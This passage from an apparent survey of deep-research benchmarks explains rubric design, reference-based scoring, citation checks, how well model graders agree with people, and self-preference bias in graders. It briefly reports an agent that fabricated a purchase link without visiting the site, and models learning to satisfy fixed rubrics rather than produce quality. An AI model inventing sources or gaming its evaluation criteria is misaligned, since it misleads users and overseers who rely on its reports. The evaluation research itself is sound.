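Implicit requirements (what a reader would expect without asking) and synthesis (connecting findings instead of listing them) together accounted for 45–50% of failed criteria. This share doesn't measure how much harder these criteria were, because implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories in the benchmark and would produce many failures even if they were no harder than the rest. Most failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria, whereas most failures on explicit requests and synthesis involved mandatory ones. The agents therefore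 tended to include the obvious background but sometimes failed to do what the user had asked.

Longer reports tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for the Gemini and OpenAI agents. Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because longer reports contain more information, but they acknowledge that graders may simply favour length. Separating the two explanations would require varying a report's length while keeping its content the same. Even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores ($0.28^2 \approx 0.08$).

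### Rubrics in the form of a tree

When a rubric's score is a weighted sum, a report can make up for almost any failure with points from other criteria. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by arranging the criteria in a tree. The benchmark has 130 tasks on the live web, such as finding products, events or papers that meet several conditions. The leaves at the bottom of each tree are yes/no checks. Each node above them combines the scores of its children, the nodes directly below it, until a single score remains at the top.

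A node's children can be critical or non-critical. If any critical child scores less than 1, the node scores 0. If all the critical children pass, the node's score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none. For a node $v$ with critical children $K$ and non-critical children $N$, this gives

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any child in } K \text{ scores below } 1,\\ \text{mean score of } N & \text{if all of } K \text{ pass and } N \text{ is not empty},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

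One task asks for a white bed frame, desk, chair, floor lamp and two-door wardrobe from IKEA for a total of $200 to $600. The total price is a critical child of the top node, and the five pieces of furniture are non-critical children. Each piece has its own checks, all of them critical. Suppose an agent's shopping list is within the budget and gets these marks:

| Item | From IKEA | White | Price correct | Two doors | Item score |
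|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed frame | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Desk | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Floor lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Wardrobe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The desk is the wrong colour, so it gets no credit for coming from IKEA at the stated price. Three of the five items pass, so the list scores $3/5 = 0.6$. A plain average of the checks would be $15/17 \approx 0.88$, because the list passes 15 of the 17 checks, including the one for the budget. If the total were $610, the list would score 0 under the tree, even though it would still pass 14 of the 17 checks.

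A score of 0.6 better reflects how much of the list a shopper can use than 0.88 does. The zero for exceeding the budget by $10 is harder to defend, since the shopper could fix the problem by choosing a cheaper lamp. Designers have to choose critical items carefully, because failing one can cancel the credit for everything else in its branch.

Some nodes are also sequential, so if one step fails, the later ones count as failed too. If a task asks for a certain paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for an email address that works.

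The tree also includes source checks. One program extracts the claims and web addresses from the answer, and another compares each claim with the text and a screenshot of the cited page. An agent that gives the right price but links to the wrong page fails the source check. In a task that required a link for buying a product on Amazon, an open-source agent from Hugging Face made up the link without visiting the site. OpenAI's Operator found the right page for a fellowship but gave an address that differed from the correct one by a few words. A grader with only an answer key would not have noticed either mistake.

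Like other citation checks, this one doesn't check whether the source is right. That hardly matters for prices on IKEA's own site, but one answer gave a year and cited two pages for it, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. The benchmark required only one supporting page.

Gou and colleagues report two results for each agent. *Partial completion* is the average score at the top of the tree, and *success rate* is the share of tasks with a perfect score. OpenAI Deep Research did best of nine systems in 2025, with a partial completion of 0.54 and a success rate of 0.28. Its answers averaged 559 words. Gemini Deep Research averaged 3,357 words and scored 0.45 and 0.18. Long answers may help less here than in *ResearchRubrics* because most tasks ask for a definite set of items, which background sections don't help to find.

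These trees take a lot of work. They have 50 nodes on average and 603 at most, and although a model drafts the grading programs, people have to correct them. The method also needs requirements that a program can check against a page, so it suits a furniture list much better than advice about a new career.

### Scoring a report against another report

*DeepResearch Bench*, which is unrelated to FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench*, takes another approach. Du and colleagues found that a model grader tended to give every report a high mark when it read them one at a time, so they have it compare each report with a reference report on the same task. Their method, RACE, has four steps:

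1. The grader sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions, and readability. It does this several times, and the program averages the results.
2. For each dimension, the grader writes criteria that suit the task and gives them weights.
3. The grader reads the agent's report and the reference report together and marks both on every criterion.
4. The program combines the marks into a weighted total for each report and calculates

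$$\text{RACE} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}}}{S_{\text{agent}} + S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

If both reports have a total of 8, the score is $8/16 = 0.5$, so 0.5 means that the agent's report is as good as the reference. If the agent's total is 6, the score is $6/14 \approx 0.43$. If it is 4, half the reference's total, the score is $4/12 \approx 0.33$ rather than 0.25. The formula also limits how high a score can go. If the highest possible total is 10 and the reference has 8, even a perfect report scores only $10/18 \approx 0.56$. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) includes a report on how the richest governments invest. It scored 55.34 on RACE's 100-point scale, which means its total was about 24% above the reference's.

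Du and colleagues took their reference reports from Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. The same product then had the highest RACE score, 48.88, followed by OpenAI Deep Research with 46.98, Perplexity with 42.25 and Grok Deeper Search with 40.24. Since Gemini's reports were scored against reports from much the same agent, one would expect a score near 50 however good or bad they were. The grader was also a Gemini model and may have given higher scores to writing in Gemini's style.

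On *DeepResearch Bench*, a score of 50 means that the grader considers an agent's reports as good as the reference reports, so an agent that scores 47 produces reports the grader considers nearly as good. Sharma and colleagues cite leading agents' scores of below 50% as support for their own finding that agents fall well short, but these scores don't mean that the agents earned less than half the available marks.

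A relative score can't show whether both reports are excellent or both are poor. If the agent's report and the reference make the same false claim, or omit the same important fact, the agent may not lose marks. The score also depends on which reference the testers chose. If they replace the 2025 reports with better ones, every agent's score will fall even though its reports haven't changed. So RACE can rank agents scored against the same references by the same grader, but it can't show whether the best of them is good enough to use.

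RACE removes citation formatting before grading, so Du and colleagues check sources with a separate method called FACT. A model merges duplicate claims and then checks each one against its cited page. This is similar to Ning and colleagues' method, but without half marks. If a report has 40 different cited claims and the pages support 32 of them, its *citation accuracy* is $32/40 = 80\%$ and it has 32 *effective citations*. The benchmark averages each figure over all tasks, with an accuracy of 0 for any report without citations.

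The two figures often favour different agents:

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |

Gemini supplied more than three times as many supported claims as Perplexity, but the averages imply roughly 25 unsupported claims per Gemini report, compared with three or four per Perplexity report. A reader might therefore prefer Gemini if they plan to check every source, and Perplexity if they will rely on the report as it stands. The effective citation count also gives trivial and important claims equal weight, so an agent could raise its total by citing sources for many minor facts.

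### Severe penalties and hundreds of criteria

The rubrics in Perplexity's *DRACO* (2026) concentrate on factual accuracy and penalize dangerous errors. Those in *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measure only how much of a subject a report covers.

| | *DRACO* | *DRBench Pro* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 144 |
| Who writes the criteria | Experts, with a model's help | A model, from Wikipedia links |
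| Total criteria | 3,934 | 44,102 |
| Average criteria per task | 39 | 306 |
| Penalties for faults | 415 criteria | None |
| Highest score | 70.5% | 57.0% |

About half of the criteria in *DRACO* check facts, and the others cover analysis, presentation and citations. Each criterion gets a yes or no. Positive weights go up to 20, but a report can lose 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation. *DRACO* divides the report's points by the sum of the positive weights, as *ResearchRubrics* does, and sets negative results to 0.

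Suppose a medical task has 34 criteria, and the positive weights add up to 200. A report misses one criterion worth 20 points and gives one dangerous recommendation, which carries a penalty of 500. Its total is $180 - 500 = -320$, so it scores 0. The penalty cancels everything else, as a failed critical node does in a tree. *DRACO* also reports a *pass rate*, which gives every criterion the same weight and counts the absence of a fault as a pass. This report passes 32 of 34 criteria, or 94%. An empty report would pass about a tenth of all the criteria, because it would have none of the faults. The pass rate avoids arguments about weights, but a serious error lowers it no more than a minor one.

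In the main test, Perplexity Deep Research using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and code tools scored 59.8%, Gemini Deep Research 59.0%, and OpenAI Deep Research using o3 52.1%. The leading system scored much higher on presentation (90.3%) than on factual accuracy (67.9%) or citations (64.6%), so good presentation is weak evidence that a report's facts are right.

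These percentages depend partly on how Perplexity developed the rubrics. Whenever its own agent scored above 90% on a task, the experts had to revise the task or its rubric, which happened for about 45% of tasks. If anything, this should have put Perplexity's agent at a disadvantage. But it also means that some of the apparent room for improvement comes from these revisions.

*DRBench Pro* builds its criteria from Wikipedia links, so it needs no experts to write them. A program starts from 48 articles and follows their links for up to three steps, which produces a tree of related subjects for each article. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep. For each task, the model picks ten main branches of a tree and writes a research request about their general theme, without listing the subjects in them. The agent sees only this request. Every link in those branches becomes a criterion, which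 a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

*Breadth* measures how well a report covers the ten branches, each of which counts equally. *Depth* measures how far it follows chains of related subjects, with more weight on the chains it develops best. If a report misses a link in the middle of a chain, it gets less credit for the links beyond it, but it doesn't lose all of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of breadth $B$ and depth $D$:

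$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}.$$

Using the geometric mean, a report with a breadth of 0.8 and a depth of 0.2 scores $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$, while a report with 0.5 for each gets 0.5. An ordinary average would give both reports 0.5. The geometric mean therefore discourages agents from covering many subjects superficially or only one in depth.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score of the 16 agents tested, 57.0%, with 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Grok 4.5 came second with 51.0%, and o3 Deep Research came third with 49.5%. Grok scored higher than o3 on breadth but lower on depth, a difference the overall scores don't show.

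The best score is lower than on *DRACO*, even though the model is newer, because the two percentages measure different things. *DRBench Pro* scores each report against a hidden tree that contains only some parts of a large subject. A sensible report could explore other parts and lose marks for it, so 57% doesn't mean that 43% of what readers need is missing. The scores still seem to reflect something readers value, since experts who rated 72 of the reports ranked them in a broadly similar order.

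Huang, Yan and colleagues also had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the trees, requests and criteria for ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first of four models, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to show that a Claude model had written criteria that favoured Claude, but the drop of nearly 17 points shows how much an absolute score depends on which person or model writes the rubric.

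### Good work that the rubric leaves out

A fixed rubric gives credit only for what its author expected. Suppose a report for the town council says that the local electricity grid can't support a bus depot until 2031. This could be the most useful sentence in the report, but it earns no points because none of the six criteria mention the grid. A report that leaves out the grid and adds a paragraph on cold weather gains three points, because the rubric covers cold weather.

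Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, had already raised this objection to marking university essays against a fixed list of criteria. Such lists commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier gathered more than 50 from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. A teacher may notice a decisive quality that isn't on the list, but can't count it without breaking the promise to mark only on the listed criteria. Under Sadler's strict test, a list covers enough only if nobody can find an outstanding essay that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a mediocre essay that is strong on all of them.

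Research rubrics have many more criteria than Sadler's examples, so they probably leave less out. But their criteria are more specific, so a report that takes a different approach is more likely to miss them. An essay can show "good use of evidence" in many ways, but a report has to look at other towns to satisfy a criterion about them.

Some direct evidence suggests that expert rubrics can miss differences in quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers scored some of it with expert-written rubrics and, in separate judgments, chose the better of two pieces. The comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half as long as rubric scoring. The difference was much smaller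 on individual judgments, where comparisons agreed with the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%.

An important weakness of the study is that the intended order may not be the true one. Yang and colleagues created the three levels by changing the instructions to the model. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the resulting differences realistic, but the "better" version may not have been better on every task. The tasks were also legal work, often on supplied documents, rather than open web research. The result is a good reason to test a rubric before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the rubrics in *DRACO* or *ResearchRubrics* fail to the same extent.

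One way to address this is to look for gaps in the rubric before using it. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes a response designed to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewer lists what is still missing. Another prompt adds a missing point as a criterion only if an expert would expect it whichever valid approach the response took. This method looks for weak work that would get full marks, which is the second half of Sadler's test. It does little for the first half, because a response written to fit the rubric is unlikely to contain a brilliant idea that the rubric left out.

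Drawing on more people's ideas also helps. *RubricAtlas* (2026) takes its criteria from many expert reports of the same type (Chinese financial research), so they don't depend on one author's foresight. But a point that no previous report has made still earns nothing. For tasks with several known solutions, *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, recommends a separate path through the rubric for each solution. This would reduce the penalty for an unusual approach if the rubric's author knows about it.

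Graders can credit unexpected findings more easily if the rubric can change after the agents have written their reports. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the predecessor of DR Tulu 2, uses this approach in training. A model reads the agent's latest attempts, proposes new criteria and keeps the ones that best separate the attempts. If the agent discovers the problem with the grid in one attempt, the grid can become a criterion. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that changing a benchmark's rubric makes scores hard to compare, because an improvement may come from the new criteria rather than the agent. A tester could solve this by regrading all the saved reports after each change, but published scores would then keep changing.

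The same survey cites a theoretical result that for any finite list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality with which the list has no correlation. No rubric can therefore suit every standard, but a careful one may still be a good guide to what a particular reader, such as a town council, wants. The survey's more serious, practical concern is that when developers train models on a fixed rubric, the models learn to satisfy its criteria and the scores stop reflecting quality.

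Graders could also do without a list and choose the better of two reports, as the lawyers did. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) says that such comparisons gave more stable results than overall marks from 0 to 10. A comparison lets a grader reward the discovery about the grid without having foreseen it. But it doesn't show what the losing report lacked, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of agents. Comparing every pair of 16 agents takes 120 comparisons per task, while a method such as RACE needs only 16. RACE still uses a list of criteria, though, so it doesn't fully avoid the objection either.

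A grader also has to recognise when an unexpected claim is true. *DREAM* (2026) argues that current graders reward fluent writing and matching citations but often can't detect false, outdated or illogical claims, because they can't do their own research. It proposes graders that search the web. Such a grader could check whether the grid really can't support the depot, but grading would then be a research task that can itself go wrong.

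None of these replies removes the objection, but it matters less for some conclusions than others. If a report for the council has no costs and no recommendation, a low score is justified whatever else the rubric leaves out. The objection matters most in comparisons between strong agents. They all tend to satisfy the obvious criteria, so they may differ in findings that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

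## How far model graders can be trusted

Scoring the 16 agents in *DRBench Pro* takes about 700,000 decisions on whether a report meets a criterion. That is far more than people could make, so a model makes them. Researchers check how often the model is right by having people judge a sample of the same criteria and comparing their judgments with the model's.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of criteria on which the model grader and human graders give the same mark. It can be high even if the model grader is useless. Suppose human graders check a report against 100 criteria and find that it meets 90 of them. A program that answers "met" every time agrees with them on 90% of the criteria but misses all 10 failures.

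*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The term $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and the people each assigned marks at random, keeping their own overall shares of "met" and "not met". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that always answers "met" has $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0.

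Now suppose a real grader also marks 90 criteria as met, but not quite the same ones.

| | People: met | People: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | 85 | 5 |
| **Grader: not met** | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is again 90%. Chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. The grader missed half of the ten failures. If the report had met only 50 criteria and the grader had correctly judged 45 of those and 45 of the other 50, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

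*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa for a benchmark in which agents research a topic and make slides, documents or spreadsheets. In a sample of 100 decisions by the benchmark's grading programs, raw agreement with an expert was 82% and kappa was 0.64. In another 100 decisions, all of which relied on a model, raw agreement was 89% and kappa was 0.69. Much of the seven-point difference in raw agreement came from chance agreement, which these figures imply was about 50% in the first sample and 65% in the second.

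Rubric benchmarks often use a third measure, *Macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" marks so that rare failures count as much as common successes. In the table above, the two scores are $170/180 \approx 0.94$ and $10/20 = 0.50$, so Macro-F1 is 0.72. When the grader and the people mark the same number of criteria as met, a two-level Macro-F1 of $F$ corresponds to a kappa of $2F - 1$.

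### What the benchmarks report

| Benchmark | Sample marked by people | Agreement, two levels | Agreement, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | 303 reports, nine people | Macro-F1 0.72–0.76 | Macro-F1 0.53–0.57 |
| *DRBench Pro* | 3,695 marks on 12 reports | Macro-F1 0.84–0.89 | Macro-F1 0.63–0.81 |
| *Mind2Web 2* | 720 checks on 30 answers, one person | Raw agreement 95% | – |

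Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as graders. When the models could answer only "met" or "not met", their agreement with human graders corresponded to a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so they were clearly better than chance but made many mistakes. Agreement was about 0.2 lower when they could also answer "partially", and Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative. Part of the drop is automatic, though, because three possible marks allow more ways to disagree, and two-level marking hides every disagreement between "partially" and "not met".

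Huang, Yan and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer graders. Gemini had the highest agreement with both two levels (0.89) and three (0.81), while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The same Gemini model reached only 0.72–0.76 on *ResearchRubrics*. Its higher agreement on *DRBench Pro* probably reflects simpler criteria, since deciding whether a report mentions how two subjects are related is easier than deciding whether it draws its evidence together. The sample covers only 12 reports, and marks on the same report are likely to share errors.

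The most impressive figure comes from *Mind2Web 2*, in which Gou and colleagues report that their grading programs were correct 99% of the time. One person who had not helped develop the programs repeated 720 of their checks and disagreed with 35. An experienced developer of the programs then discussed these 35 with that person. They attributed 27 to errors by the person and seven to errors by the grader, and in the remaining case the cited sources contradicted each other. The reported rate is based on the seven grader errors in 720 checks, which gives 99.03%.

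This calculation assumes that the person and the grader were both right on the other 685 checks, where they agreed. But the person made 27 mistakes that the grader avoided, and may also have made a few of the same mistakes as the grader, which nobody looked for. A recheck of a random sample of the agreements, preferably by someone who didn't build the grader, would show roughly how many there were. The true rate is probably still high, because each check covers something narrow, such as whether a desk is white.

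### When experts disagree with each other

Agreement with people is a weaker test of a model grader when the people disagree with each other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues had five experts with postgraduate degrees rank computer-science reports from six systems. Two experts judged each of 600 pairs of reports and agreed on 55.0%. The model grader agreed with the experts on 51.6%. Ties were possible, so chance agreement is below 50%, but neither figure is high.

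On the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict, the grader matched them only 62.4% of the time. It agreed with an expert nearly as often as another expert did, but that doesn't show the grader is accurate, because the experts often disagreed with each other.

Agreement also depends on which reports people compare. Hwang and colleagues found that it rose substantially when they kept only three systems of clearly different quality. A published agreement figure may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on the best agents, whose reports are much closer in quality. Hwang and colleagues also collected figures from other benchmarks, including *DeepResearch Bench*. Its experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time and the grader agreed with the experts 71.3% of the time, but that test used four systems and the two studies may have treated ties differently.

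A grader that does well on one set of reports may do much worse on another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 200 Chinese reports from *DeepResearch Bench* and 640 newer ones in Chinese and English. It measured how often a grader's scores ranked two reports in the same order as experts' scores did. With a rubric, GPT-5.2 matched the experts' order 71.0% of the time on the older reports and 44.3% on the newer ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched it 72.0% and 57.1% of the time. Both did worse on both sets without a rubric. A tester who starts using new agents or new kinds of task therefore can't rely on an agreement figure from earlier reports.

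### Errors that graders miss

Planting an error in a report avoids the problem of disagreeing experts, because the researchers know which version is worse. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite one passage of a report to introduce a specific fault, such as missing evidence, while keeping the writing fluent and the rest of the report unchanged. Two people checked every pair. The researchers did the same with agents' traces, for a total of 472 pairs, 200 of them pairs of reports.

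Fourteen graders then scored each version separately. A grader passed only if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest pass rate on reports, at 47.5%, compared with 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The highest pass rates on traces were 45.7% for reasoning faults and 54.5% for tool-use faults.

Giving both versions the same score counts as a failure here, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that tossing a coin would do better. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on faults in reasoning, which would be almost impossible for a grader that guessed between the two versions, so it must have given many pairs equal scores. The graders probably failed mainly because they didn't detect the fault, rather than because they scored the faulty version higher.

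Graders detected more faults when given only the relevant part of a report. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's result on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. But some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect in the whole report. These results apply more directly to general quality scores than to long lists of specific criteria, because a specific criterion, such as whether a report gives the lifetime cost of an electric bus, specifies what the grader should look for.

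Suppose a report says that a town cut its fuel costs by 12% and links to a council document. If the rubric contains the correct figure, the grader can compare the two. Otherwise it has to open the document, because a grader that sees only the report can judge little more than whether the claim sounds plausible. Seeing the evidence helps, but graders still make errors. Hwang and colleagues had people and a model grader judge the same claims using excerpts from the sources. The grader agreed with the people 75% of the time on whether citations were relevant and 69% of the time on whether they fully supported the claims, and it was usually more lenient. The checker in *DeepFact* (2026), which does its own searches, sometimes missed important evidence, misread a source that closely matched the claim or overlooked part of a long sentence. Four of the seven grader errors in *Mind2Web 2* occurred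 because the evidence was in a section of the page that opens only when someone clicks on it.

Longer reports scored higher in *ResearchRubrics*, but they also had more room to satisfy the criteria. In *DRACO*, OpenAI Deep Research with o3 produced about 24,900 tokens per task, nearly three times as many as the leading Perplexity system, but scored 18 points lower. The longest report therefore doesn't always win, but graders could still have a smaller bias towards length, since the systems differ in many other ways.

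When Wang, He and colleagues planted errors in fluent text, model graders often overlooked them. The results don't show whether a confident tone makes this worse, because the researchers didn't vary tone separately. A direct test would add or remove phrases such as "the evidence suggests" in one report, keep every claim and source the same, and compare the scores.

### Graders that favour their own family

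A model may also grade its own output, or that of related models, too leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. For criteria that an output had failed, they compared how often a grader wrongly passed its own output and that of unrelated models. Some graders were over 50% more likely to make this mistake with their own output.

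On coding tasks, the ratio between GPT-5's two error rates was about 20, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on those tasks, with 97% of its marks correct. When both error rates are small, a large ratio between them may change a score very little.

The effect of self-preference on scores was easier to see in HealthBench, a test of medical chat whose criteria require more judgement. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of graders did. Some graders showed the opposite bias and judged their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that penalise a fault, and stronger on communication than on accuracy. Combining the votes of five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

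Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to stop graders from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside graders did, and it favoured other models from its family by about as much. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. These results show that benchmarks should check for this bias, but the study didn't use long research reports, so it can't tell us how large the bias is for research agents.

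### What happens when the grader changes

Whether a grader's errors matter for a ranking depends on whether they affect every agent equally. Suppose a grader correctly passes a share $t$ of the criteria that a report meets and wrongly passes a share $f$ of those it doesn't. If all criteria have equal weight and the report really meets a share $q$ of them, the expected score is

$$S = tq + f(1 - q).$$

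Suppose a grader passes 90% of the criteria an agent meets ($t = 0.9$) and 20% of those it fails ($f = 0.2$). An agent that meets 60% of the criteria scores 0.62, and one that meets 55% scores 0.585. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, but the better agent still leads. Now suppose the weaker agent is from the same model family as the grader, and the grader wrongly passes 30% of its failures instead of 20%. Its score becomes $0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.45 = 0.63$, which is higher than the better agent's 0.62. Adding tasks would not correct this error, because it consistently raises the weaker agent's score.

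Replacing the grader can reveal such differences. *DRACO* gives the scores of the same systems with three graders:

| System | Graded by Gemini 3 Pro | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, using Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity, using Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
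| OpenAI, using o3 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |
| OpenAI, using o4-mini | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |

Every score was 15 to 24 points lower with GPT-5.2 as the grader than with Gemini 3 Pro, so a claim such as "the best agent meets 70% of the criteria" depends heavily on the grader. Most of the drop was common to all the systems, and the top four stayed in the same order with all three graders.

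The rest of the ranking was less stable than *DRACO* suggests. OpenAI's o3 agent led Claude Opus 4.5 by more than five points with Gemini as the grader, tied with it under GPT-5.2 and trailed it by nine points under Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between second and third place was 7.4 points under Gemini but less than one point under either of the other graders.

Switching from the Gemini grader to the Claude grader raised the scores of the two plain Claude models by 10 and 12 points, while the average gain across all seven systems was about four. This would be consistent with a bias towards the grader's own model family. But the Perplexity systems also ran on Claude models and gained only three to five points, so something else about the plain models' reports may explain their larger gains. There was no sign of a similar bias with GPT-5.2 as the grader, since the score of OpenAI's o3 agent fell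 by about the average amount.

*DRACO* also ran each grader five times, and Gemini's overall scores varied by only a few tenths of a point. This shows that the grader was consistent, but not that its scores were correct.

Several graders can also share an error. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the grader's ranking of the six systems had a correlation of only 0.40 with the experts' ranking, largely because the grader rated Elicit's reports more highly than the experts did. Without Elicit, the correlation was 0.70. The researchers suspect that reformatting all the reports to look alike made Elicit's less attractive to people, so the grader's error may not explain the whole difference. All the alternative graders they tried had correlations between 0.40 and 0.53. A ranking that holds under different graders is more credible, but the graders' scores still need to be compared with people's,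 separately for each agent.

### Rubrics written by models

Changing the grader does not change the rubric, and models increasingly write rubrics too. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their human-written criteria with extra wording and examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people on two-level grades fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The researchers think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Short examples written by people raised agreement slightly, so the extra detail alone was probably not the problem.

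This experiment tested one way of rewriting criteria. Models can do better when they work from evidence, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it wrote the criteria for *DRBench Pro* from Wikipedia. But Claude Opus 5 came first on that benchmark, which raises the worry that the criteria may favour Claude models. The grader was a Gemini model, but using a different grader can't correct a biased rubric. When Kimi K2.6 rebuilt ten of the cases, Claude Opus 5's lead shrank. Its average rank among four models slipped from 1.2 to 1.8, while Grok 4.5's improved from 2.5 to 1.9.

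### Benchmarks whose makers come first

Perplexity created *DRACO*, and Perplexity's product ranks first on it. A company can favour its own agent without dishonesty, because its staff know what their users ask for and have designed both the product and the test around it. Google researchers also wrote *DeepSearchQA*, and Google's agent had the highest number of fully correct answers in the January 2026 results.

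Perplexity took several precautions. The LLM Data Company helped design the rubrics, and 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on them. Experts revised a task or its rubric if Perplexity's agent scored above 90%. The main grader came from Google, a competitor. Perplexity also published the other two graders' results, the tasks, the rubrics and the grading code, so outsiders can grade new reports themselves and look for criteria that seem to suit one product.

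These measures make a biased grader an unlikely explanation for Perplexity's first place. Its best system led Claude Opus 4.6 by 10.7 points with the Gemini grader, 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and 5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all three graders used the same tasks and rubrics, so their agreement can't rule out bias in the tasks or rubrics themselves. Perplexity chose its main grader using an internal study of how well graders agreed with people, so outsiders would have to repeat the study to check that choice. The most useful independent test would be for another group to write new rubrics for the public tasks, without seeing any agent's reports, and check whether Perplexity's system still comes first.

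## Comparing models and scaffolds on the same tasks

An agent's score reflects both its model and its scaffold, so when one agent beats another, either could be the reason. To separate the two, researchers can run every model with every scaffold on every task and grade all the output the same way. This grid design lets them compare models using the same scaffold, or scaffolds using the same model.

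### The grid design

The invented table below shows the share of 100 tasks that two models complete with two scaffolds.

| | Simple loop | Loop with a written plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Model B | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| Average | 47% | 49% | 48% |

The planning scaffold raises Model B's score by 12 points over the simple loop, perhaps because B otherwise stops at the first plausible answer. It lowers Model A's score by 8 points, perhaps because A fails to update the plan and repeats steps it has finished. Model A therefore ranks first when both models use the simple loop, but Model B ranks first when both use the planning scaffold. Averaged across the two models, the scaffolds' scores differ by only two points, which hides how much the choice of scaffold affects each model.

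Statisticians call this an interaction. Its size in each cell is

$$\text{interaction} = \text{score} - \text{model average} - \text{scaffold average} + \text{overall average}.$$

For Model B with a plan, this is $56 - 50 - 49 + 48 = 5$, so B scores five points higher with the plan than would be expected from its average and the plan's average. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests every combination of ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks, and uses the same calculation.

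The comparison works only if the tester keeps everything else the same, especially the tools, search engine, step limit, token budget and prompt. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, changing the search engine shifted GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points. Runs on the live web should also take place at about the same time.

Equal settings don't always give models equal resources. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks on live websites, allowed each model 100 steps and counted every call to the model as one step. GPT-5.4 averaged about two actions per call, while Claude Opus 4.6 always took one, so GPT-5.4 could take roughly twice as many actions within the limit. Reasoning settings are also hard to match. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude models 4,096 reasoning tokens at "high" effort, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its settings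 allow.

The model itself can change during a test. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name, so results from before and after the switch would appear to come from the same model.

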